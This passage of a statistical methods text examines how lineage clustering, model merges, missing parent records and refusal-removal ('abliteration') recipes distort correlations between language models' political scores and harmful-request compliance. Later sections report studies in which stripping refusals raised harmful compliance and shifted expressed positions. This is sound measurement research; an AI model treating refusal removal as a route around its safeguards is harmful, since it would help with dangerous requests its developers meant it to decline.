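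$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j \mathrm{Corr}(x_i,x_j)\,\mathrm{Corr}(y_i,y_j)$$

The sum runs over all pairs of models, including each model paired with itself. The $n$ self-pairs contribute 1 each. If every lineage has $m$ models, each model also has $m-1$ relatives, and each of these pairs contributes $\rho_x\rho_y$. Pairs from different lineages contribute nothing. The total is $n[1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y]$, so

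$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y}{n}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y}$$

Cameron and Miller give a matching factor for the variance of a regression slope. The same principle applies to time series. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* describes corrections that multiply the two series' autocorrelations together.

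With 400 models in 8 lineages of 50, and invented intraclass correlations of 0.6 for ideology and 0.5 for compliance, the denominator is $1 + 49 \times 0.6 \times 0.5$, or 15.7, and the effective sample size is about 25. The standard error rises from 0.05 to about 0.20. A pooled correlation of 0.25 is then only 1.3 standard errors from zero instead of 5, so we can no longer distinguish it from no correlation. The approximate 95 percent interval widens from [0.15, 0.35] to [−0.14, 0.64].

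Testing more fine-tunes of the same eight bases barely increases the effective sample size, which approaches the number of lineages divided by $\rho_x\rho_y$ (about 27 here) as each lineage grows. Adding lineages increases it much more, as the table shows for the same two intraclass correlations.

| Lineages | Models per lineage | Total models | Effective sample size | Standard error | 0.25 in standard errors |
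|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 25 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 500 | 4,000 | 27 | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 49 | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 108 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 211 | 0.07 | 3.6 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 0.05 | 5.0 |

A tester who can afford 400 evaluations should therefore spread them over many bases if the aim is a precise pooled correlation. (Comparing models inside a lineage requires several from each, so the last row would be useless for that.)

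### Why the usual formula gives a different answer

Readers who have met effective sample sizes before have probably seen the version for an average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to panels of language models that vote on the right answer to a question. The errors of its nine judges correlated at 0.39 on average, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

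The formula for the effective sample size of an average contains one intraclass correlation, while the formula for a correlation contains the product of two. In the example of 400 models, the effective sample size is about 13 for average ideology and 16 for average compliance, but 25 for the correlation between them. Using the formula for an average on the correlation would overstate how much clustering reduces the effective sample size.

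The difference can be much larger. If ideology has an intraclass correlation of 0.6 and compliance has one of zero, the 400 models are still equivalent to only 13 independent models for estimating average ideology, but all 400 count toward the correlation. A lineage of unusually right-leaning models does not produce a misleading correlation by chance if its members are no more alike in compliance than unrelated models are. It is therefore worth checking whether both scores cluster before heavily discounting a published correlation.

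### Few lineages and unequal ones

The effective sample size is a rough guide, particularly with as few as eight lineages. *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2026) explains that the number of groups matters far more than the number of observations. Researchers usually compare the result with a t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of groups. With eight lineages, an estimate has to be about 2.4 standard errors from zero to pass the 5 percent threshold, compared with the usual 2.0. In the example, the correlation would have to reach about 0.47.

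There is no agreed minimum number of groups. Cameron and Miller say that "few" can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50, depending on the data. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, reports that tests using 11 to 20 models as the groups give false positives 8 to 12 percent of the time instead of the nominal 5 percent. MacKinnon considers any single cutoff a severe oversimplification, because results can be unreliable even with many groups if their sizes differ greatly.

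Lineages on the Open LLM Leaderboard differ greatly in size. Jin and colleagues' analysis included 332 fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B and 65 of Qwen2.5-3B. For unequal groups, Cameron and Miller replace $m-1$ with $\bar{m} - 1 + \mathrm{Var}(m)/\bar{m}$, where $\bar{m}$ is the average group size. Variation in size therefore lowers the effective sample size further.

What counts as a group is also debatable. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are separate bases but come from one company, and Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer makes errors more alike. Suppose the eight lineages in the example are the eight most common bases on the leaderboard. Grouping them by developer gives four clusters of 200, 100, 50 and 50 models. If models from one developer were as alike as models from one base, the effective sample size would fall from 25 to fewer than 10. That assumption is pessimistic, and the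 true figure is probably between the two. MacKinnon warns that groups that are too narrow leave out real dependence, but broad groups may be too few to give reliable results.

One practical check, which MacKinnon discusses for regressions, is to leave out each group in turn and repeat the calculation. With $G$ lineages, the standard error of the correlation is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(r_{(g)}-r\right)^2}$$

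where $r_{(g)}$ is the correlation without lineage $g$. If removing any of seven lineages leaves the correlation at about 0.25 but removing the eighth brings it down to 0.02, the standard error is about 0.22. More usefully, the analyst learns that a single base is responsible for nearly the whole result.

None of this affects a purely descriptive claim about the 400 tested models. The effective sample size of 25 applies when the eight lineages are used to draw conclusions about other lineages, including those of base models not yet released. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers present comparisons between models as descriptions of the ones they tested when there are very few independent groups of models.

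### False precision and confounding

Clustering makes the coefficient look more certain than it is. It can also make the coefficient a misleading estimate of the effect of fine-tuning, because the base model affects both scores. Jin and colleagues describe the base model as a common confounder of all the benchmark scores on the leaderboard. Fine-tunes of stronger bases tend to do better on every benchmark, so two benchmarks can correlate across models even if training that improves one has no effect on the other.

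The same could easily happen with ideology and compliance. A developer chooses the text a base model learns from and how thoroughly to train it to refuse. Suppose one company's base model leans left and often refuses, while another's is closer to the center and rarely refuses. Their fine-tunes will tend to inherit both traits. Across the two groups, models further right will comply more, even though no fine-tuner has changed a model's compliance by changing its politics.

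In the example of 400 models, the two scores have intraclass correlations of 0.6 and 0.5. A correlation of 0.46 between the lineage averages would then produce a pooled correlation of 0.25, even if the scores were unrelated within every lineage.

Correcting the standard error does not solve this problem. If the tester found 400 lineages with ten fine-tunes each, and the intraclass correlations and the pooled correlation stayed the same, the effective sample size would be about 1,080. The pooled correlation of 0.25 would then be more than eight standard errors from zero, and the tester could be confident that it was not due to chance. But it would still come entirely from differences between base models, so it would give no reason to expect that fine-tuning a model to be more conservative would increase its compliance.

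The way fine-tuners choose base models adds to the problem. Jin and colleagues estimated the average effect of fine-tuning on each benchmark, adjusting for the computing power used to train the base. They found a gain of about 14 points on instruction-following and a loss of about 4 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They caution that these figures are causal effects only if people apply the same mix of training to different bases, which they doubt. Someone who wants a mathematics model may pick Qwen because it responds well to mathematical training. Similarly, people who want an uncensored model for dark fiction may favor a base that already refuses little, and if that base also leans right, their choice strengthens the pooled correlation.

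To remove the base model as a confounder, the analyst can subtract each lineage's average from its models' scores and correlate what is left. A regression with a separate intercept for each lineage, which Cameron and Miller call a fixed-effects model, does the same thing. They advise clustering standard errors even then, because smaller groups can remain inside the larger ones. Pupils in the same classroom, for example, are more alike than pupils across the whole school. Similarly, fine-tunes of one base may be more alike if the same person made them.

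## Hugging Face family records: merges and missing parents

An analyst has to know which lineage each model belongs to before subtracting lineage averages. On Hugging Face, the main evidence is an optional field where uploaders name a model's parent. Many uploaders leave it empty, and a merged model has several parents, which may come from different lineages.

### What the records contain

Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models on the hub in 2025. A model's metadata includes tags for its license, languages, task and parent. From these tags, they found 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent, and nearly 120 million pairs of siblings, meaning fine-tunes of the same parent. The average fine-tune therefore has about 1,250 siblings, so a few popular parents must account for many of the pairs. Some chains of descent are nearly 40 generations long.

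The study then measured how similar the metadata of related models was, giving more weight to rare terms. Members of one family were more alike than random pairs, but siblings were more alike than a parent and its child. If fine-tuners changed the parent in random directions, the opposite would happen, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. Fine-tuners apparently tend to make the same kinds of changes, such as choosing more permissive licenses and narrowing the list of supported languages toward English.

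The resemblance is in metadata, not behavior, and some of it may come from software that fills in the tags automatically. Behavior could still follow the same pattern. If most fine-tuning removes some refusals, the fine-tunes of a base model will resemble one another in a way that the base does not, and the base model's compliance score will be a poor estimate of its lineage's average.

### How many parents are missing

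Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) found in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* that over 60 percent of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their heritage, at a time when the hub held about a million models. The figure is often repeated as the share of models that document no parent. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, credit it to the researchers behind the Model Atlas, a map of public models proposed later in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

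According to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), 60.38 percent of 55,280 models had no model card, the page that describes a model. Cards have since become more common, and 67 percent of the models in Laufer and colleagues' data had one. But a card doesn't have to name the model's parent. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) cites an analysis of 63,000 models in which only 30.2 percent specified their base model.

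Probably 60 to 70 percent of models have no parent listed. Some of these are base models, which have no parent, so the share of fine-tunes with a missing parent could be lower. Records are also more complete for models that people test. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) used 2,934 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard that had at least some lineage metadata. About 39 percent of them were base models or had incomplete records.

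Dropping the undocumented models is risky because their makers may differ from other uploaders. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tunes often carry looser licenses than their parents, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. An uploader who ignores a license has a reason not to name the parent. If such uploaders also publish more uncensored models, an analyst who keeps only documented models will lose many of the models that comply most with harmful requests.

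### Merges have several parents

Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their main analysis, noting that they were much rarer than other derived models. Their comparison covers the whole hub, which also holds image and speech models. Among the language models in Tamura and colleagues' leaderboard data, merges were nearly as common as fine-tunes (28 percent versus 33 percent).

Dropping merges from an analysis can remove more than half of a model family. Tamura and colleagues examined the descendants of Qwen2.5-7B in detail. Of these 143 models, 81 are merges and 62 are fine-tunes. (Their main text gives the total as 145, but their appendix and their own division of the data both give 143.)

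A merge has a clear lineage if both parents descend from the same base, but a merge of a Llama-3-8B fine-tune with a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tune belongs to two lineages. The analyst could assign it to the first parent listed, as Laufer and colleagues did when they measured the shape of family trees, but the order of the list may be arbitrary. Treating all connected models as one lineage also has a problem. Laufer and colleagues expect that, as merging spreads, nearly every model on the hub could end up in a single connected group, which would leave no separate lineages to compare.

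### How much a merge adds

Suppose that models A and B have independent ideology scores with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that their equal merge M scores exactly halfway between them. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(M)=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(M,A)=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Corr}(M,A)=\frac{\sigma^2/2}{\sigma\cdot\sigma/\sqrt{2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.71$$

If model M is a merge of A and B and its ideology score is the average of theirs, testing M provides no new information, and including it can make a pooled correlation less precise. For example, suppose there are 200 independent parents and 100 merges, each from a different pair, and compliance averages in the same way and is unrelated to ideology. The correlation across all 300 models is then about as precise as one from 192 independent models, which is worse than using the parents alone. This happens because multiplying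 M's ideology by its compliance produces terms that pair A's ideology with B's compliance. Those terms add noise and carry no information about how the two traits are related within a model.

A merge is more redundant when its parents share a base, because the parents are not independent. If the parents' scores correlate at $c$, the merge's score correlates with each parent's at $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, or 0.89 when $c$ is 0.6.

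All this assumes that a merge's behavior is the average of its parents' behavior. Merging roughly averages the weights, but behavior is not a linear function of the weights. A merge of a model that always refuses and one that never does might refuse half the time, or it might behave almost exactly like one of them.

Tamura and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether merges average their parents. They predicted the benchmark scores of 18 models from the Qwen2.5-7B family by averaging the scores of each model's close relatives. The predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.61 on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, but at only 0.18 on instruction-following. The test is weak because half of the 18 models were fine-tunes and the standard error of a correlation from 18 models is about 0.24. Still, it gives some reason to doubt simple averaging for compliance, which is arguably more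 like instruction-following than like reasoning. An analyst could check directly by comparing each merge's compliance with the weighted average of its parents'.

### Methods from the study of languages

Linguists who look for correlations between features of languages have a similar problem. Spanish and Portuguese share many features because both descend from Latin, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence about which features go together. Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, explain that linguists have usually dealt with this by sampling languages with no known relation to each other. One such sample contains only 50 languages. The equivalent here would be to test one fine-tune per base model, which would leave most of the available models unused.

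Biologists used to sample species in a similar way. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein proposed keeping all the species and comparing the differences between relatives instead, which he called independent contrasts. If two fine-tunes of one base have ideology scores of 0.5 and 0.1 and compliance scores of 0.40 and 0.25, the differences are 0.4 for ideology and 0.15 for compliance. Whatever both models inherited unchanged from the base cancels out, so these differences reflect only what happened after the two models separated.

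To use the whole tree, the analyst replaces the pair with an average, compares that average with its nearest relative, and continues down to the root. A tree of $n$ models in which every split has two branches gives $n-1$ contrasts. The analyst divides each contrast by the standard deviation expected from the amount of separate change on the two branches. The results are independent and have equal variance, so the analyst can use them in an ordinary correlation.

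The contrasts are independent only if no two of them cover the same changes, so the method requires a tree in which each model has a single parent. The analyst also has to know which models are nearest relatives. A merge of models A and B doesn't fit in such a tree because it has two parents, and its difference from A partly repeats the difference between A and B.

Felsenstein's method also requires a model of how traits change. He assumed that a trait is equally likely to drift up or down at every step, so its variance grows in proportion to time. Laufer and colleagues' finding about siblings suggests that fine-tunes' metadata does not change this way. If behavior also drifts in one direction, say toward fewer refusals with each generation, a contrast between a first-generation and a fifth-generation model will partly measure the number of training rounds. That number would confound the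 correlation if it also affected ideology.

Accounting for ancestry can change a correlation substantially. Jäger and Wahle (2021), in *Phylogenetic typology*, studied 1,626 languages from 175 lineages, many with only one language. One question was whether languages that put the verb before the object, as English does, also put words like "in" and "from" before the noun. The raw frequencies imply a correlation of about 0.92. Giving every lineage equal weight lowers it to about 0.86. Their own estimate, from a model of how languages change along their family trees, is 0.64, with a 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 0.75. An adjustment of that size might eliminate a correlation that started at 0.3.

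### Replacing the tree with a matrix

A more general method, which Macklin-Cordes and Round trace to Alan Grafen in 1989, puts the relationships into a regression. The analyst predicts compliance from ideology as usual, $y_i = a + b x_i + e_i$, but allows the errors of related models to be correlated. A relatedness matrix $V$ holds the expected covariance for every pair of models. The estimates of $a$ and $b$ are

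$$\begin{pmatrix}\hat a\\ \hat b\end{pmatrix} = (X^\top V^{-1}X)^{-1}X^\top V^{-1}y$$

where $X$ has a column of ones and a column of ideology scores. The inverse of $V$ reduces the influence of models that mostly repeat their relatives. With a tree in which every split has two branches, and with Felsenstein's assumption about change, this regression gives the same slope as independent contrasts.

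Unlike contrasts, the matrix doesn't have to come from a tree. Let $p_{ij}$ be the weight of parent $j$ in model $i$, and let $u_i$ be whatever is new in model $i$. A fine-tune has one parent with weight 1, and an equal merge has two with weight 0.5. If each model's error is the weighted average of its parents' errors plus the new part, then

$$e_i = \sum_j p_{ij}e_j + u_i, \qquad V = (I-P)^{-1}D\,(I-P^\top)^{-1}$$

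where $P$ contains the parent weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the variances of the new parts. For A, B and their equal merge M, with parents of variance 1 and nothing new in the merge, this gives

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.5\\0&1&0.5\\0.5&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has no inverse because M is completely redundant. In practice, the merge's score will contain some measurement error, which adds to the last entry and makes the matrix invertible.

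A simpler option is to give a merge weighted membership in several lineages. Write $w_{ig}$ for model $i$'s share in lineage $g$, with the shares adding up to one:

$$x_i = \mu + \sum_g w_{ig}\alpha_g + \varepsilon_i$$

A merge that is 70 percent from one lineage and 30 percent from another gets 0.7 of the first lineage's effect $\alpha_g$ and 0.3 of the second's. Its covariance with an ordinary member of the first lineage is $0.7\sigma_\alpha^2$, compared with $\sigma_\alpha^2$ between two ordinary members. These weights are easy to include in a mixed-effects model, but they account only for what the merge inherits from the bases. The full matrix also includes any traits that the parents acquired through their own fine-tuning.

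Both methods assume that a merged model's behavior is an average of its parents' behavior. A sensible check is to repeat the analysis without merges and see whether the estimate changes much. Neither method removes confounding by the base model, so the analyst still has to subtract lineage averages.

### Inferring parents from the models themselves

When the records are missing, an analyst can try to infer a model's parent from its weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model's weights stay close to its parent's. Horwitz and colleagues linked models by the distance between their weights. To decide which of two linked models was the parent, they counted extreme weights, which tend to become fewer during fine-tuning. In tests on four collections of 105 vision models, the method was given the number of family trees. It sorted every model into the right tree and recovered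 between 83 and 100 percent of the links within the trees. The method allows only one parent per model, so it cannot record all the parents of a merge.

Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA infers which base a model came from without downloading the whole model. It samples weights at the same positions in every model of the same shape and compares them with samples from known bases. For a model with seven billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes. In a test on 13 language models with parentage documented by their publishers, it ranked the right base first among eight candidates every time. None of 107 wrong pairings passed its threshold for a match.

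That result is encouraging, but the test was small, and 13 successes out of 13 are compatible with a true success rate of about 80 percent. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. No method based on weights can detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs.

modelDNA can also estimate the proportions of a merge. Because merging roughly averages weights, a sample from the merge is roughly the same average of samples from its parents, and a regression with coefficients that add up to one recovers the proportions. For Monarch-7B, a merge whose maker published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the estimates were 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29. An analyst could use such estimates as parent weights in a relatedness matrix, or add them up by base to get membership shares. However, the user has to supply the list of possible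 parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool a list for AlphaMonarch-7B that included grandparents but not the actual parent, it assigned 0.44 of the weight to a grandparent.

In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) infer parentage without access to the weights. They give a model questions with fixed answers and record the probability it assigns to those answers. Training on a task raises the probabilities for that task's examples, and the model's descendants keep part of the increase. A child should therefore differ from its true parent on only one task and from more distant relatives on several.

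The researchers built 25 family trees of seven or nine models each. Their main method identified 74 percent of parents when they used the actual training examples, and 56 percent when they used other examples from the same source. Guessing that every model comes directly from the base model would get 32 percent right. The method requires a list of all the tasks, assumes that no model is missing from the tree, and excludes merges. It also starts from models already known to share a lineage, so it can't sort a leaderboard's models into lineages. Where weights are public, as they are for community fine-tunes, measuring the distances between them works better. This recovered every link in the same trees, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

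### What a wrong parent does to the estimate

A mistake inside a lineage, such as confusing a parent with a grandparent, does not affect lineage averages, but it does affect parent-child contrasts because the analyst compares the wrong models. Assigning a model to the wrong lineage is more serious. The analyst then subtracts the wrong average, so the model's scores still contain the difference between the two base models, and the within-lineage correlation partly reflects the correlation between lineages.

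If a share $q$ of models is assigned to the wrong lineage at random, and there are many lineages of equal size, the differences between the recorded lineage averages are only $1-q$ times the true differences. Subtracting these averages therefore removes only $(1-q)^2$ of the between-lineage covariance and leaves $1-(1-q)^2$. With 10 percent of models in the wrong lineage, 19 percent of that covariance remains.

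In the invented case from earlier, the scores are unrelated within every lineage, the lineage averages correlate at 0.46, and the intraclass correlations are 0.6 and 0.5. If every model were recorded in the right lineage, the analyst would find a within-lineage correlation of zero. With 10 percent of models in the wrong lineage, the analyst would find 0.09, and with 30 percent, 0.18. In a large sample, the analyst could mistake either value for an effect of fine-tuning. The errors also make members of a lineage look less alike than they are, so the analyst would overestimate the effective sample size.

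Assigning an equal merge of two lineages entirely to one of them is a milder version of assigning a model to the wrong lineage. If the merge's traits are the average of the two lineages' traits, it contributes about a quarter as much unwanted covariance as a model placed in a completely wrong lineage. The total could still be substantial in a family where most models are merges.

Real errors are unlikely to be random, because base models with similar names or the same architecture are easier to confuse. Confusing two bases will matter less than the calculation suggests if their ideology and compliance scores are similar, and more if the scores are very different.

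To account for uncertain ancestry, Jäger and Wahle sampled 1,000 plausible trees for each language family and averaged over them when fitting their model, so that uncertainty about the trees widened the final intervals. An analyst of fine-tunes could similarly draw many possible sets of parents, with likelier parents appearing more often, and compute the correlation for each set. This requires good probabilities for each possible parent, but Bin Adil and Aamir warn that modelDNA's probabilities are less trustworthy than its rankings.

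## Models with refusals removed: shared recipes

Subtracting lineage averages removes what models inherit from their base, but not differences among fine-tunes of the same base. Many of those differences come from the recipe, and people often apply one recipe to many bases. Recipes that remove refusals, by training or by editing the weights directly, are widely reused and can have a large effect on harmful compliance. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), removing refusals raised a Llama model's compliance with HarmBench requests from 14.5 to 55.5 percent.

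If the recipe that removes refusals also shifts answers to a political questionnaire, it confounds the correlation between ideology and harmful compliance scores. Two studies from 2026 compared models' behavior before and after refusal removal. Neither used a left–right questionnaire, but their results suggest several ways the recipe could change a model's score on one.

### Side effects in two model families

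Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, each in its original form and in a version with refusals removed. ("Abliteration" is a common name for one type of refusal removal.) A single uploader had made both modified versions. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether each of 60 Polish stocks would go up or down in the coming week. The test covered 18 weeks, with five predictions per stock each week, always from the same analysts' reports, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The task gave the models nothing to refuse, and the originals never refused it, so any difference between versions is a side effect of removing refusals.

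Both modified models were more optimistic than their originals. Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often (95 percent interval 8.5 to 16.0), and Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The stock market's rise over the period can't explain the gap, because both versions received the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell.

The models also stated their confidence in each decision on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen. The intervals for both changes exclude zero, so the changes differ in direction, although Gemma's average barely moved. The recipe's effect depends on the base model, so an analyst can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every model that used it.

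Fafuła preregistered three hypotheses, and the data clearly confirmed only the one about optimism. The hypothesis about very low confidence failed because the models almost never reported confidence that low. The third concerned words expressing doubt, but Fafuła did not fix the word list until after the run. The study also covers only one uploader's models, one task, one language and one assigned role. Fafuła notes that the shift might be general positivity or agreeableness, unrelated to finance.

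The modified Gemma came with an outdated prompt template that garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. Someone testing hundreds of community models might not notice the error. If an uploader includes the same faulty template with many models, those models' scores could all shift together for a reason unrelated to their weights.

### Statements about Taiwan and Tiananmen

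In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) used questions much closer to a political quiz. Ko compared Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and the Chinese model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each with one community version that had refusals removed. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts on 22 pairs of statements, of which 16 concerned Taiwan's status, three concerned the Tiananmen events of 1989, and three were controls about other countries.

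Each of the 19 pairs on Taiwan and Tiananmen has one statement that fits the position of Taiwan's constitution and government, or the documented record of 1989, and one that fits Beijing's position. A model's score is its average probability of answering yes to the first kind minus its average probability of answering yes to the second, so it runs from −1 (Beijing's position) to 1 (Taipei's). Ko asked everything in English, Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China).

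The table gives the average probability of a yes before and after refusal removal.

| Model and script | Taipei's statements | Beijing's statements | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, Traditional | 0.62 → 0.71 | 0.09 → 0.12 | +0.05 |
| Bolt, Simplified | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.31 → 0.35 | +0.06 |
| Bolt, English | 0.63 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.12 | +0.05 |
| Qwen, Traditional | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.59 → 0.33 | +0.30 |
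| Qwen, Simplified | 0.39 → 0.47 | 0.69 → 0.53 | +0.25 |
| Qwen, English | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.50 → 0.34 | +0.38 |

Asked directly in Traditional Chinese, Bolt was more likely than before to agree both that Taiwan is a country (0.22 before, 0.51 after) and that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China (0.42 before, 0.60 after). This looks like a stronger tendency to agree rather than a new opinion about Taiwan.

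In a small pilot, the modified Bolt switched to yes on whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, and Ko wrongly inferred that refusal training had been hiding a pro-Beijing view. The full study showed that the original model had been nearly undecided on that wording. On two other wordings, the modified model still almost always said no.

Scoring statements in pairs does not completely cancel the tendency to say yes. Based on the averages in the table, Bolt's odds of saying yes in English rose by nearly 60 percent for both kinds of statement. The same increase in odds moves a probability of 0.63 much further than one of 0.08, so Bolt's score still rose slightly toward Taipei.

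Qwen's expressed position did change. The modified version was much less likely to accept Beijing's statements, so a greater tendency to agree can't explain the change. When asked open questions about 1989, the original refused 23 times out of 27 and the modified version never did. But the modified version's probability of answering yes to "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" was still at least 0.77 in every script.

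Other models may have the opposite tendency. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five unmodified models questions about legal texts, wording each question several ways. In English the models leaned toward "no", and four of the five did so even when "no" meant agreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. A tester therefore has to measure each model's tendency rather than assume it matches the human habit of agreeing.

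Ko's study covers only two models, one modified version of each, and 22 pairs of statements. All the models were heavily compressed copies, which may respond differently from full-precision ones. The original Bolt refused only once in 243 open answers, so there was little refusal to remove. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, acknowledges sharing the reference position. The results also depend on wording, since replacing "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and naming the People's Republic in full moved every model toward Taipei's position.

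### From the recipe to both scores

These findings suggest three paths from refusal removal to an ideology score, in addition to its direct effect on compliance:

$$\text{compliance} \leftarrow \text{recipe} \rightarrow \begin{cases}\text{fewer refused questions}\\ \text{more agreement}\\ \text{a different expressed position}\end{cases} \rightarrow \text{ideology score}$$

The first two paths depend on how the quiz scores refusals and on whether it has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements. On the third path, the model's answers favor a different side even after the tester accounts for refusals and agreement, as Qwen's did.

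None of these paths contains an arrow from ideology to compliance. Suppose that half of a set of models have had their refusals removed, which raises compliance by 0.41 (the difference in the criminal-law study) and moves the ideology score 0.3 points to the right. Suppose also that the two scores are unrelated among models with refusals removed, and unrelated among the rest, with standard deviations of 0.15 for compliance and 0.5 for ideology in each group. If $\pi$ is the share of models with refusals removed, and $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the shifts in ideology and compliance, then

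$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)=\pi(1-\pi)\,d_x d_y = 0.25 \times 0.3 \times 0.41 \approx 0.031$$

and the correlation is 0.23. If every lineage has the same half-and-half mix, subtracting lineage averages leaves this covariance unchanged.

The correlation would be the same even if the 0.3-point shift were a real change of position that the quiz measured perfectly. Right-leaning models would then comply more, but moving a model to the right by some other means might not change its compliance.

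Ko's study includes one such method, a four-sentence system prompt describing the Republic of China (Taiwan) as a sovereign state. The prompt raised the modified Qwen's score on the sovereignty pairs from 0.20 to 0.97 in Traditional Chinese, without changing the model's weights. Running a set of harmful requests with and without such a prompt would test whether changing a model's expressed position this way affects its compliance, but Ko did not do this.

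### When to adjust for the recipe

An analyst can add the recipe to a regression of compliance on ideology:

$$y_i = a + b x_i + c R_i + e_i$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if model $i$ has had its refusals removed and 0 otherwise. Whether $R$ belongs there depends on the question. If the question is whether ideology affects compliance, the recipe is a confounder, and Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, explain that adjusting for a common cause removes the bias it creates.

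Adjusting for the recipe can also help when the recipe does not affect ideology. Someone who wants a right-wing model without limits might train it on partisan text and separately remove its refusals. The maker's aim then affects both scores, but it affects compliance only through the recipe, so adjusting for the recipe is enough unless the partisan text also weakens refusals.

In estimating the effect of refusal removal on compliance, the recipe is the treatment. The ideology score may be a mediator, like birthweight in the smoking example, and adjusting for it would block the part of the effect that passes through it. Suppose refusal removal raises compliance by 0.30 directly and also moves ideology by one point, which raises compliance by another 0.10. The whole effect is 0.40, but the regression above gives $c = 0.30$. To estimate the whole effect, the analyst should leave ideology out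 of the regression.

It is therefore a mistake to run one regression and report $b$ as the effect of ideology and $c$ as the whole effect of the recipe. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* calls this the "Table 2 fallacy", a name that Westreich and Greenland popularized in 2013. The fallacy is to print every coefficient from one regression in a single table and read them all as comparable effects.

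A single coefficient $c$ may also be too simple, since the recipe's side effects can differ between base models. The analyst can let $c$ vary by lineage if each lineage has enough models both with and without the recipe.

### Missing recipe labels

Uploaders often don't record the recipe. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face, 21 percent of the original uncensored models had nothing in their metadata to indicate the technique, and another 17 percent had only its general type. Training data is even harder to trace. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1 percent of 1.9 million models on the hub listed their training datasets. Model cards help only somewhat. In a manual inspection of 500 cards for *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), about 68 percent had no information on training data and about 85 percent omitted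 details of the training process.

Missing labels weaken the adjustment disproportionately. In the example with a correlation of 0.23, suppose a fifth of the models with refusals removed are unlabeled, so the analyst counts them as ordinary. One in six of the models counted as ordinary then has had its refusals removed, and a third of the spurious covariance remains after adjustment.

Filling in missing labels by checking which models rarely refuse harmful requests uses the outcome to define the confounder. Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for an effect of the outcome generally creates bias. If the analyst sorts models into those that comply and those that refuse, and then compares only models within each group, compliance will vary little among the models compared, so a real effect of ideology will look smaller than it is.

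Comparing a model's weights with those of its base avoids this problem. Ko did this for both pairs. In Bolt, for example, exactly 100 of the 843 blocks of weights had changed, all of them among those the uploader had declared. This is useful evidence about the recipe but not proof, because, as Ko notes, fine-tuning only those blocks would produce the same pattern.

### One author, many lineages

One uploader in 10a Labs' data published uncensored versions of models from 72 base families in 79 days, and 22 uploaders made 31 percent of the original uncensored models. Models from the same uploader may share a recipe, a dataset and packaging errors even if their bases are unrelated. Models therefore cluster by uploader as well as by lineage. A popular dataset can also create a cluster when many uploaders train on it.

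The earlier formula for the variance of a correlation assumed that models from different lineages are independent. Suppose instead that each author made $k$ models, all in different lineages, and that the scores of two models by the same author correlate at $\tau_x$ for ideology and $\tau_y$ for compliance. The same calculation over pairs of models now gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)\approx\frac{1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y+(k-1)\tau_x\tau_y}{n}$$

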